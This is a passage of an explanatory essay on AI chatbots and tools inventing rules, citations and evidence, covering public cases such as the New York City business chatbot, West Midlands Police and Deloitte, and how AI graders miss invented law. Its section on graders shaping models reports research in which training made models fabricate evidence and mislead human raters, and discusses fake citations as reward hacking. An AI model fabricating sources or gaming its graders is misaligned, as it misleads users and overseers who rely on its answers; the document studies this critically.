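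More than a year later the chatbot was still unreliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes auditors asking it about disposing of business waste. It replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Users asked it more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors emphasised that 71 percent of the ratings were negative, while the city preferred to divide negative ratings by all responses, which gave about 2 percent. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a business owner wrongly told that he could keep some of his workers' tips might well have rated the answer positively.

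The city also claimed that more than 95 percent of answers were accurate. It had left some questions out of the total, and when the auditors put them back, the weekly rates for August fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. The corrected rates still count every error equally, whether an answer gave a wrong opening time or invited someone to break employment law.

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, almost two years after the journalists exposed the errors. By law, a new office to assess the algorithms city agencies use had to exist by June, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that there was no sign of it.

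The false permissions came from journalists testing what the chatbot would tell an employer. Their tests don't show how many employers asked, or how many of those then took their workers' tips.

### The football match that never happened

The false content in the West Midlands Police case was evidence. In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, through which the council, the police and others advise on large events, considered a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On October 16 it decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend. A police report to the group then cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, on November 9, 2023. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) confirmed that there was no such match. Someone involved told Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces, that the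 reference to the match came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

The police wrote this report for a meeting on October 24, eight days after the group had decided on the ban, so the fictitious match cannot have caused that decision. The match could still have helped keep the ban in place, because the group's chair wanted the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

Other false claims had reached the chair earlier. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the UK parliament's Home Affairs Committee, a police commander wrote to the chair on October 10 about disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played there in 2024. The letter contained questionable information, some of it from an AI search. The committee found that the police view of events in Amsterdam had tipped them towards recommending a ban. The letter's errors are therefore more likely to have influenced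 the decision than the match that made headlines. The extent of their influence is uncertain, since Cooke found that the police did not repeat them when they briefed the group on October 16.

AI did not cause all of the errors. The October 24 report claimed that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors it was 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". The report also claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas the Dutch police said that a group, apparently pro-Palestinian, had thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Officers who already expected trouble would have found it easy to accept a fictitious match involving troublesome visitors.

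No law required the ban, and the advisory group was free to question the evidence. The committee concluded that the group had not questioned it firmly enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record. False evidence from a trusted body can therefore have much the same effect as a false rule when recipients do not feel able to challenge it.

The Sunday Times raised doubts about the report on November 23, a month after the police wrote it. Guildford told the committee on December 1 that the match came from "social media scraping", and on January 6 that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. On January 12, 80 days after the October meeting, he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot. The committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised his lack of curiosity.

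Guildford stepped down that month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026). In August 2026 the IOPC, the police conduct watchdog, announced it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. One allegation is that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

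Maccabi's supporters missed the match, but an assessor can't attribute that to AI alone. The police also had intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors, and both Cooke and the committee accepted that the risk was real. The ban damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, largely because officers had not consulted local Jewish representatives beforehand. The false claims made all of this worse by giving people good reason to doubt the rest of the evidence.

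### Reports that cite nonexistent sources

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind the government's scheme for penalising people on benefits who miss their obligations. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how a researcher spotted references to academic works that did not exist. According to letters the department released, the report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title, apparently for a point about system design that the article did not make.

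A newspaper asked about these works on August 22, 2025, seven weeks after the date of the report. Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. After finishing the review, Deloitte staff had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations to complete in the required style. Staff checked the results and corrected some errors but missed others. This seemingly clerical task carried a risk because the tools could invent any details missing from a draft citation.

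Most of the invented material in Deloitte's report was evidence, but the report also misdescribed a legal authority. Deloitte had used AI to shorten its summary of Deanna Amato's court case against the government, and the published summary contained mistakes. The report was about whether a government system was following the law.

Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings. This is plausible if it used AI only at the end, for the citations, and the errors would then not matter under the materiality test. But Deloitte had an obvious interest in saying so. A client also pays for an independent review partly so that it can trace the conclusions to their sources, and false citations prevent this even if the conclusions are right.

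The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment. A Senate hearing learned that Deloitte had done so, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The refund was A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22 percent, so the public paid for most of a flawed report. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and admitted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

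A similar case occurred in May 2025, when the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report with fabricated sources. Haber considers generative AI the likely cause. Officials first called the problem "formatting issues" and then released a revised version. As in the previous case, the invented material was evidence, but this time it appeared in a document that could influence health policy.

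### Whether inventions spread

Haber's worry about repetition applies to reports like these. In his account, a professional overlooks an AI error and includes it in a report or brief, others cite that document without knowing AI was involved, and eventually institutions base decisions on the claim. He thinks AI errors are more dangerous in this respect than human ones. People make different mistakes, which colleagues tend to catch one at a time, but a model can give the same false precedent to lawyers in several firms, who then appear to confirm one another.

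The best evidence he cites for such repetition comes from programming. Researchers analysed 576,000 samples of AI-written code and found that up to 21.7 percent of the software packages that models recommended did not exist. When they repeated their queries, 43 percent of the invented names came up consistently. But different models are less likely to invent the same thing. In the study of academic citations described earlier, citations that three or more models produced were nearly always real. A false consensus is therefore most plausible among people who use the same model.

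The six cases in this section give his theory limited support. Only the West Midlands case clearly shows false claims moving from an AI search into one official document after another. Police officers put some of them in a letter, repeated them in a longer report, drew on that report for their media messages and defended them before parliament. Even there, nobody can say that the ban depended on the false claims. Cursor's users passed an invented rule to one another, but the company stopped it quickly. The other four cases include no later official decision that rested on the false content. The clearest example of such a decision remains the Georgia divorce order, in which a judge signed a ruling based on two nonexistent cases.

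Haber anticipates this objection and concedes that the effect is hard to prove, because people know about an invention only once somebody has caught it, and catching it tends to stop it from spreading. This is a fair point, and known cases probably understate the problem. But it also means that a lack of examples could never count against the theory, which therefore needs a better test.

A researcher could draw several hundred government reports from 2024 at random, check every reference, and search later documents for any invented ones. This would find inventions that nobody had complained about and show how often other people repeated them. If hardly any turned up again, Haber's fear would look exaggerated. If many did, the researcher could then check which decisions had relied on them. Until someone does this, an assessor should treat spread as a real possibility that makes an invented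 source more serious in documents many people will cite, but should not add it to the harm of every invented source.

| Case | What was false | Who acted on it | How it came to light | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | A rule: false refund term in a real policy | A customer, who bought two tickets | The airline admitted the error after 89 days | The customer, until the tribunal's award 15 months after the chat |
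| Cursor | A rule: invented one-device policy | Customers, who reportedly cancelled | Users shared the reply online and a co-founder soon denied it | Anysphere, and customers who gave up a product they wanted |
| New York City | Rules: false permissions to break the law | Unknown | Journalists tested the chatbot about six months after its launch | Potentially workers and tenants; the city paid for the chatbot |
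| West Midlands Police | Evidence: a nonexistent match and false claims about disorder | Police officers and possibly the advisory group | A newspaper raised doubts after a month; the force admitted using AI after 80 days | Possibly the excluded supporters; also public trust in the force |
| Deloitte | Evidence: nonexistent works, plus a misdescribed court case | No known later decision | A researcher and a newspaper, after seven weeks | The Australian public, apart from a 22 percent refund |
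| White House health report | Evidence: fabricated sources | No known later decision | Journalists, within the month | Unclear |

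## Grading the outputs: why they are rated harmless, and how to test the grader

In most of these cases, the harm depended on what somebody did after reading the output, and some of it affected people the output didn't mention. A grader usually sees only the output. Suppose a housing charity asks an AI model to rate its chatbot's answers for harm, from 0 (harmless) to 10 (severe). The answer about section 903 could easily get a 0, even though a family might lose its home because of it.

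A grader could rate the answer harmless for several reasons. The rubric may list dangerous topics and hostile language, and the answer contains neither. The grader may be unable to look up the cited section. The citation may make the answer look better, and advice to obey the law sounds cautious. The grader also scores one answer at a time, without information about who will read it.

There is direct evidence that graders can miss false law, but the evidence that citations sway them is mixed. The case against topic-based rubrics, cautious wording and scoring without a reader rests mainly on reasoning about how grading works. Most of the studies measured quality or accuracy rather than harm, so applying their results to harm ratings is an inference.

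### An answer with nothing alarming in it

A charity that wanted a quick harm rubric might list the kinds of content it never wants its chatbot to produce and allow up to two points for each. The chatbot's answer to the tenant would score as follows.

| Criterion | What the answer contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for violence or crime | None | 0 of 2 |
| Hatred or harassment | None | 0 of 2 |
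| Encouragement of self-harm | None | 0 of 2 |
| Sexual content | None | 0 of 2 |
| Threatening or abusive tone | One polite sentence about the law | 0 of 2 |
| Total | | 0 of 10 |

Each of these scores is correct. The rubric would flag a chatbot's explanation of how to frighten a tenant out of her home, but it has no criterion for a false legal duty. Adding a criterion for false information would help only if the grader knew that section 903 was false.

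A false prohibition may also be harder to notice than a false permission. If the chatbot told a landlord that he could change the locks, a grader might see the danger to the tenant without knowing any housing law. But telling the tenant to leave by a supposed legal deadline looks prudent. Ending with "Consider seeking legal advice" would make the answer seem even more responsible, though she would have only seven days to find an adviser.

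*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some indirect support for this. AI graders chose between pairs of answers and tended to favour unemotional wording, even when a rewrite had changed only the tone. A false rule stated calmly at least avoids the penalty for emotional wording.

Scoring answers one at a time also hides inconsistencies between them. If three answers to the same question cited sections 903, 417 and 88, a grader that saw them together would have evidence that the chatbot was guessing. Ye and colleagues mostly avoided scoring answers individually because context can easily sway a grader that has no reference answer to compare with.

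### Graders that missed false law

The closest test of a grader on invented law is *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025). Three AI models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a fictional case. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria taken from the committee's documents. One criterion, worth 30 points, was whether the judgment relied on existing, necessary and applicable laws.

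| Model that wrote the judgment | Legal provisions: committee | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 37 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The committee found that Claude's judgment cited nonexistent articles and that others cited real provisions or rulings that did not fit the case. GPT-4o passed all three judgments comfortably, although none had reached the pass mark of 50 with the committee. A topic-based rubric can't explain this, because the rubric included a direct question about whether the laws existed. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o also had the correct legal analysis for comparison, but the workflow they describe includes no step for looking up a provision.

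The judgments also impressed the human examiners until they read more closely, which suggests that a hurried human grader might do little better than GPT-4o. The experiment covers only three texts and one grader, now an old model, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

Graders can do better when they have to classify every citation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an AI grader sorted 5,140 legal citations from 15 models into correct (53.2 percent), real but wrong for the claim (45.2 percent) and nonexistent (1.6 percent). A three-person legal team then checked the citations in a subset of answers. The grader's flags for wrong or invented citations matched the team's findings in 91 percent of cases, and the grader never flagged an answer the team passed.

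That result is encouraging, but if the grader raised no false alarms, every disagreement must have been a bad citation that it missed. The result also provides little evidence about invented authorities, because about 97 percent of the citations the grader marked as bad were misdescribed authorities.

Letting the grader search a register is an obvious remedy, but gaps in the register can mislead it in either direction. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes an index of statutes built from the citations in court decisions. A sparse version of the index flagged 54 citations from one AI system as unsupported, but all 54 were real statute articles. An earlier version of the study reported that 13 to 21 percent of citations were hallucinated. The true share was at most a fraction of a percent, and gaps in the index accounted for the rest.

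*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found the opposite error when it tested whether four AI graders could tell that a cited document was no longer in force. With a correct record of replacements, the graders did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the graders caught markedly fewer of the affected documents than they had by reading the texts without a record, and they usually expressed no doubt. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete brought three of the four most of the way back to their performance without a record, including the false alarms. A charity that gives its grader an incomplete archive of circulars should therefore tell the grader about the gaps.

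### Whether citations raise the score

Chen and colleagues had already shown in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that fabricated citations could make AI graders less accurate. Ye and colleagues measured the effect in six models. They took 150 pairs of answers, had an AI model add a made-up source to one answer in each pair, and checked whether the grader still made the same choice. They also had the graders repeat some choices with nothing changed, because a grader's choice can vary even when the answers are the same.

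| Grader | Same choice when nothing changed | Same choice after a fake citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

Fake citations clearly changed some graders' choices but hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's. The repeated choices may cover more pairs than the 150, so the smaller differences are doubtful. The measure also counts every changed choice, including any in which the grader switched away from the answer with the fake source. In the case studies, however, graders explicitly favoured answers for having citations. Invented books and quotations influenced them more than invented web addresses did.

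All six models are out of date, but *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found similar weaknesses a year later. It labelled answers with a supposed source and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare them. Both graders preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary human's, and ranked those labelled as coming from an AI or an unknown source lower still. Unlike the graders that openly praised fake citations, these two did not acknowledge the labels' influence when explaining their verdicts, so a charity cannot rely on its grader's explanations to reveal this kind of bias.

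The same concern applies to rules that are not laws. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a grader might rate an answer citing a nonexistent telecoms standard above a correct answer with no citation, and that engineers might then configure equipment to follow that standard.

Human raters also seem to reward citations, even irrelevant ones. On Search Arena, a public website, users put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes on 13 models and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they had an AI model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so a one-unit lead in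 either, on the study's scale, would raise an answer's predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

These are correlations, and length could partly explain them, since longer answers also won more often and have room for more citations. The voters were choosing the answer they liked and weren't asked to rate harm. Still, the result fits the experiment described earlier, in which citations slightly raised people's trust and few people checked them.

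In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) built a deliberately naive scorer that rated answers only on surface features, such as how many citations they had and whether the authors and journals looked plausible. He used it to compare answers from a finished chat model with answers from the raw model it was built on, which had learned only to predict text. The chat model's answer scored higher in 86 percent of 3,600 pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, they tied in 856 of 904 pairs, so the scorer was rewarding the number of citations, and how scholarly they looked added almost nothing. This shows what a grader that never checks sources would reward, though commercial graders may not work that way.

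### When graders' scores shape the model

Developers train models towards answers that graders rate highly, so a grader's blind spot can affect what a model later writes as well as how its outputs are scored. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that a reward program predicts people will approve. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students judged computer programs in the same way, with ten minutes for each program.

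Training barely made the answers more accurate, but it made wrong answers more convincing. With a reward model based on the public's votes between chatbots, raters accepted 70.2 percent of wrong answers about the passages after training, up from 46.7 percent before. For the computer programs, the figure rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. Both versions fabricated evidence, but raters found the trained version's more persuasive. In one example, the trained version supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The raters could check the passage in front of them, but the tenant would have to find the act herself.

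These numbers should be treated with caution. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In the blog version of their critique, they say they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown.

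Naboulsi's experiments leave a similar gap in the evidence. When he asked finished models for citations, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 34 to 74 percent. Three of the four raw models he tested fabricated less when asked for citations. These results are consistent with training having rewarded the appearance of sources, but the finished models may simply have been better at following instructions. To show that the reward caused the fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the behaviour changed.

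### Citations do not always make a model more trusting

The largest test of how models respond to citations suggests that a fake reference can also make a model doubt something true. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduced AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine with real and fabricated references. The study tested seven models and compared their answers with those they gave to the same kinds of claims without a reference.

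Fabricated references raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, by 3.2 points (DeepSeek V3.2) to 22.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Real references also raised it in six of them. On false claims, fabricated references made three models more sceptical, cutting their error rates by 6.5 to 13.9 points, but raised the error rates of three others by up to 4.6 points. The seventh model's error rate hardly changed.

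Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. But a model that deferred to a reference would have accepted the true claim attached to it. Some models may have noticed that the reference looked wrong and rejected the claim along with it. A grader that reacted this way might mark down good advice because of a faulty citation, which is a different problem from rating bad advice as harmless.

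Legal claims were the least affected, but this offers little reassurance about section 903. The claims came from multiple-choice questions about what courts had held, and the fabricated references gave an author, a publication and a year. A model might ignore an invented law journal article and still accept an invented section of a statute. Error rates on legal claims were also low to begin with.

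AuthorityBench used an AI model to decide whether each answer was wrong. This grader had the correct label for the claim but could not check whether a reference existed. If an answer expressed doubt about the claim because the source could not be found, the grader may not have reliably distinguished reasonable doubt about the reference from an error about the fact.

### When a low rating is right

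An invented authority does not always deserve a high harm rating. A novelist may have asked for a fictional statute, or a false section of a law may be cited for a deadline that is correct anyway. In the boy's prosecution, the High Court held that the citation of a nonexistent case had made no difference. A chatbot might also invent a library rule that only leads someone to return a book two days early.

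Rating every invented authority as severe would also cause problems. The charity's staff would spend time on trivial errors, and a developer who trained on those ratings might end up with a chatbot that never cites the law, which would make its answers harder to check. A tenant who got no answer might do worse than one who got an accurate answer with a wrong section number.

A fair grader therefore needs to consider what is likely to happen after someone reads the answer. The zero in the topic-based table is wrong because a frightened tenant may well act on the answer. Zero could be right for an answer that no one would act on.

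### Estimating the expected harm

An assessor can make that judgment explicit by multiplying four estimates:

expected harm = chance the reader believes the rule × chance it goes unchecked × chance she acts on it × cost if she does

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of action should leave out tenants who would have moved out anyway.

For the tenant, suppose the chance of belief is 0.6, the chance that nobody checks is 0.7 and the chance of action is 0.4. Leaving early might cost her £5,000 in moving expenses, higher rent and the loss of any chance to dispute the notice. The expected harm is

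0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4 × £5,000 = £840

The same formula gives very different results for other readers and rules.

| Output and reader | Believed | Unchecked | Acted on | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day deadline, read by the tenant | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | £5,000 | £840 |
| Seven-day deadline, read by a housing lawyer advising her | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | £5,000 | £5 |
| Invented £1 library charge, read by a borrower | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | £1 | £0.65 |

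All of these inputs are guesses, so an assessor should try a range. With low estimates for the tenant (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2), the expected harm is £150. With high ones (0.8, 0.9 and 0.6), it is £2,160. If the charity treats anything above £100 as serious, the harm is serious throughout the range, and the assessor doesn't need exact figures. If the range straddled £100, it would be worth finding out more about the readers.

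The estimate can miss some kinds of harm. A tenant may act on a rule she doubts, so "believes" has to include taking the rule seriously enough to act on it. Someone who checks the rule and finds it false still loses an afternoon and perhaps a night's sleep. The estimate should also include harm to other people, such as waiters whose employer reads that he may take their tips.

The number of readers matters as well. The expected harm from the library charge is 65 pence for one borrower, but £65,000 if 100,000 borrowers read it. A grader that scores one answer for one reader can be right about that reader and still miss a large total harm.

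### Testing a grader with matched answers

An assessor can test whether a grader responds to false authority by giving it answers that differ only in the authority they cite. Six short versions of the tenant's answer are enough to start. Three give the true notice period of two months, and three give a false one of seven days. In each set of three, one version cites the real section 12, one cites the invented section 903 and one cites nothing. The grader might give these harm ratings out of 10.

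| Notice period in the answer | Section 12 (real) | Section 903 (invented) | No authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven days (false) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This grader seems to detect that something is wrong with a seven-day deadline, but adding any citation halves the harm rating. It also rates answers the same whether they cite section 903 or section 12, with no sign that it checked which one exists. A grader that looked up the law would rate all three seven-day answers as much more harmful. It might rate the two-month answer citing section 903 as slightly more harmful than the one citing section 12, because somebody could waste time looking for a section that doesn't exist.

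One set of answers proves little, so the assessor should repeat the test with many different rules. Suppose the grader rates 100 false answers, each with and without an invented citation. It gives the cited version a lower harm rating in 30 pairs, a higher one in 10 and the same one in 60. If citations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in 1,000 tests.

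The assessor should also submit some answers twice, unchanged, as Ye and colleagues did, to see how much the ratings vary. When Naboulsi sent 500 citations back to his AI grader with the same instructions, about one verdict in six changed. The assessor should check each invented authority too, since a made-up case name may belong to a real case. Naboulsi searched four databases for each of his fictitious works and rejected any that resembled a real one.

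If a rating is too low, changing one thing at a time can help to show why.

| Change to the test | What a higher harm rating would suggest |
|---|---|
| Add a rubric question on whether each cited authority exists and supports the claim | The original rubric left this out |
| Give the grader the full text of the act | It had been unable to check |
| Remove the citation | The citation had made the answer look safer |
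| Remove "Consider seeking legal advice" | Cautious wording had lowered the rating |
| State that the reader is a tenant holding an eviction notice | The grader had not considered who would act on the answer |

Several changes might raise the rating. A rubric question about existing laws may not be enough on its own, because the GPT-4o examiner in Poland already had one.

### Comparing the grader with experts

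Comparing matched answers shows what influences a grader, but not how many harmful outputs it misses in ordinary use. To measure that, the assessor needs a sample of outputs that experts have rated after looking up the law. At least two experts should rate each output independently, so the assessor can see how far they agree. Naboulsi labelled all of his test citations himself and acknowledges this as a limitation.

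Suppose experts examine 200 outputs and call 60 of them harmful. The grader flags 20, and the experts agree with 15 of those flags.

| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Grader: harmless | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The grader misses 45 of the 60 harmful outputs, even though it agrees with the experts on 15 + 135 = 150 outputs, or 75 percent. A grader that rated every output harmless would miss all 60 and still agree with the experts 70 percent of the time.

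Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The experts call 30 percent of outputs harmful and the grader 10 percent. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated, both would say "harmful" for 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 percent of outputs and "harmless" for 0.70 × 0.90 = 63 percent, which makes 66 percent agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining 34 points that the grader achieved:

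(0.75 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance, so this grader is much closer to chance.

A different grader could have the same 75 percent agreement and be far more useful. If it flagged 90 outputs and was right about 50, it would miss only 10 harmful outputs, and its kappa would be about 0.48. It would also raise 40 false alarms instead of 5. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed output does and how long a false alarm takes to check. If each missed output did £100 of harm on average, the 35 extra catches would prevent £3,500 of harm, while a caseworker might clear the 35 extra false alarms in a day.

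Agreement becomes even less informative when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose the original grader, which catches a quarter of harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 1 in 28 harmless ones, rates 2,000 outputs, of which 60 are harmful. It would miss 45 of the 60, but its agreement with the experts would rise to 94 percent because most of the outputs are harmless and it rates nearly all of those correctly. Only about 15 of its 84 flags would be correct, and its kappa would fall to about 0.18.

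Naboulsi had this problem when he tested his own grader, which could search the web. Its ratings matched his labels on 96 percent of 50 citations, above the 90 percent he had required in advance. But 88 percent of those citations were real, so marking every citation real would have scored 88 percent. The four-citation difference could have been chance. He then drew a second sample of 150 citations that included many more fabricated ones. On that sample, the grader did clearly better than marking every citation real, and it detected 78 percent of the fabrications. An assessor can likewise add harmful outputs to the sample if she weights the results back to their normal frequency before estimating overall accuracy.

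High agreement with experts is also little evidence that a grader is accurate if the experts miss the same errors. Khurana and colleagues validated their grading on 1,500 outputs that two researchers had labelled, and report a kappa of 0.83. The two researchers labelled the outputs using the prompt, the model's answer and the correct label for the claim. This may have been enough to decide whether an answer was factually wrong, but agreement with their labels would not show whether a grader can recognise a nonexistent source.

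A grader that passes a test once may not stay reliable. During Naboulsi's study, his grader began checking citations less thoroughly and calling more of them fabricated. For questions about well-known works, the share of citations it accepted as real fell from 66 to 55 percent, although the mix of material had hardly changed. Its checking later recovered, but its verdicts remained harsher, and he could not establish why. A charity might notice such a change if it gave its grader the same expert-rated outputs every month.

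## Reducing invention and unchecked deference

Even after a grader finds invented rules, someone still has to keep people from acting on them. The model produces the tenant's seven-day deadline, she reads it on a website, and a lawyer or official may then repeat it. People can intervene at each point, but later interventions depend more on someone busy or frightened checking the rule.

### Models that decline and models that look things up

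Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, for example by scoring it with the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose. When their paper came out in September 2025, OpenAI also published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

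On SimpleQA, the newer model got slightly fewer questions right and far fewer wrong, but it left more than half unanswered. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to decline to answer. SimpleQA is also deliberately hard and isn't a test of law.

The value of a more cautious chatbot depends on who else can answer the questions it declines. Suppose a charity's chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 tenants and invents an authority for 45 of them. A more cautious version answers 700 and invents an authority for 7, so it prevents 38 inventions by declining 200 more questions. At £840 of expected harm per invention, the estimate used earlier for the tenant, that avoids £31,920 of harm, or about £160 per extra question declined. The charity should prefer the cautious version if an adviser can answer those questions for less than £160 each. If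 it has no adviser, a tenant may take her question to another chatbot that always answers.

Retrieval leaves fewer questions unanswered, because the model searches official texts before it writes. Hicks describes a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener for real cases instead of guessing. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, legal research tools that use retrieval did better than general chatbots but still hallucinated often. Finding real cases also doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well. In Harvey's tests, some of which used the CourtListener connector, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up.

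A trusted database can also contain a fake. UNC Law Library recounts that when Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with an unsearchable image without links. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer. This is consistent with the replacement having worked, but the case was so notorious that lawyers may have avoided it anyway.

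### Links, lookups and labels

Many products add a link to the source, but the experiment by Ding and colleagues suggested that people can trust a link without opening it. One plausible reason is that human writers risk embarrassment when they attach an exact reference to a false claim, so readers can reasonably take the reference as a sign of care. The same inference fails for AI output because the risk of embarrassment doesn't deter a model.

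The nearest evidence comes from a university course that gave students AI-written study materials labelled as verified by an expert. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports that students seemed to rely on the label instead of checking systematically. This was fairly sensible, because they knew the expert from their tutorials. But a label can stay up after the checking has become cursory, for instance when there is too much material to review in the time available. The study recommends recording who checked what, and when. A housing charity could print the name of the adviser who last compared an answer with section 12, and the date.

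Printing the provision beside the answer would be better than linking to it. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the source text noticed more errors than people who got an AI-written explanation. If the software had to copy the text from the official code, it would have nothing to print for section 903. But many provisions are long and hard for a tenant to follow.

Automatic lookup can catch an invented citation before anyone reads it. The software extracts each citation from the draft answer, searches a register, and compares the name, court and year with what it finds. If something doesn't match, it holds the answer back. Free Law Project already offers developers such a lookup for American cases. The software has to check more than the citation number, because Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation.

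The software also needs to withdraw the claim along with the source. If it deleted only "Under section 903", the tenant would still read that she must leave within seven days, and she would have lost the one detail she could look up. However, if the register the software checks is incomplete, most of the answers it withholds may rest on genuine authorities.

Labelling a bot's answers costs almost nothing but probably does little to reduce deference. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI, and adding a disclaimer in the first experiment made no difference. Schneiders and colleagues likewise found no sign that labelling put people off ChatGPT's legal advice. A label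 is still useful because it tells a customer that she has not yet heard from a person. A Cursor user who knew that "Sam" was a bot would have had a reason to ask the staff before cancelling.

A company can go further and let its bot state a rule only when the bot can show the passage in the company's documents, and otherwise pass the question to staff. Cursor's bot could not have shown a passage for the one-device policy, which did not exist. Air Canada's bereavement policy did exist, so this restriction alone would not have stopped the airline's chatbot from getting a term wrong, though showing the passage might have alerted the customer to the error. These are predictions from two cases, not measured results. The restriction takes staff time and requires the company to keep its documents current, but without it the company may have to pay for what its bot tells customers, as Air Canada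 did.

### What a warning can do

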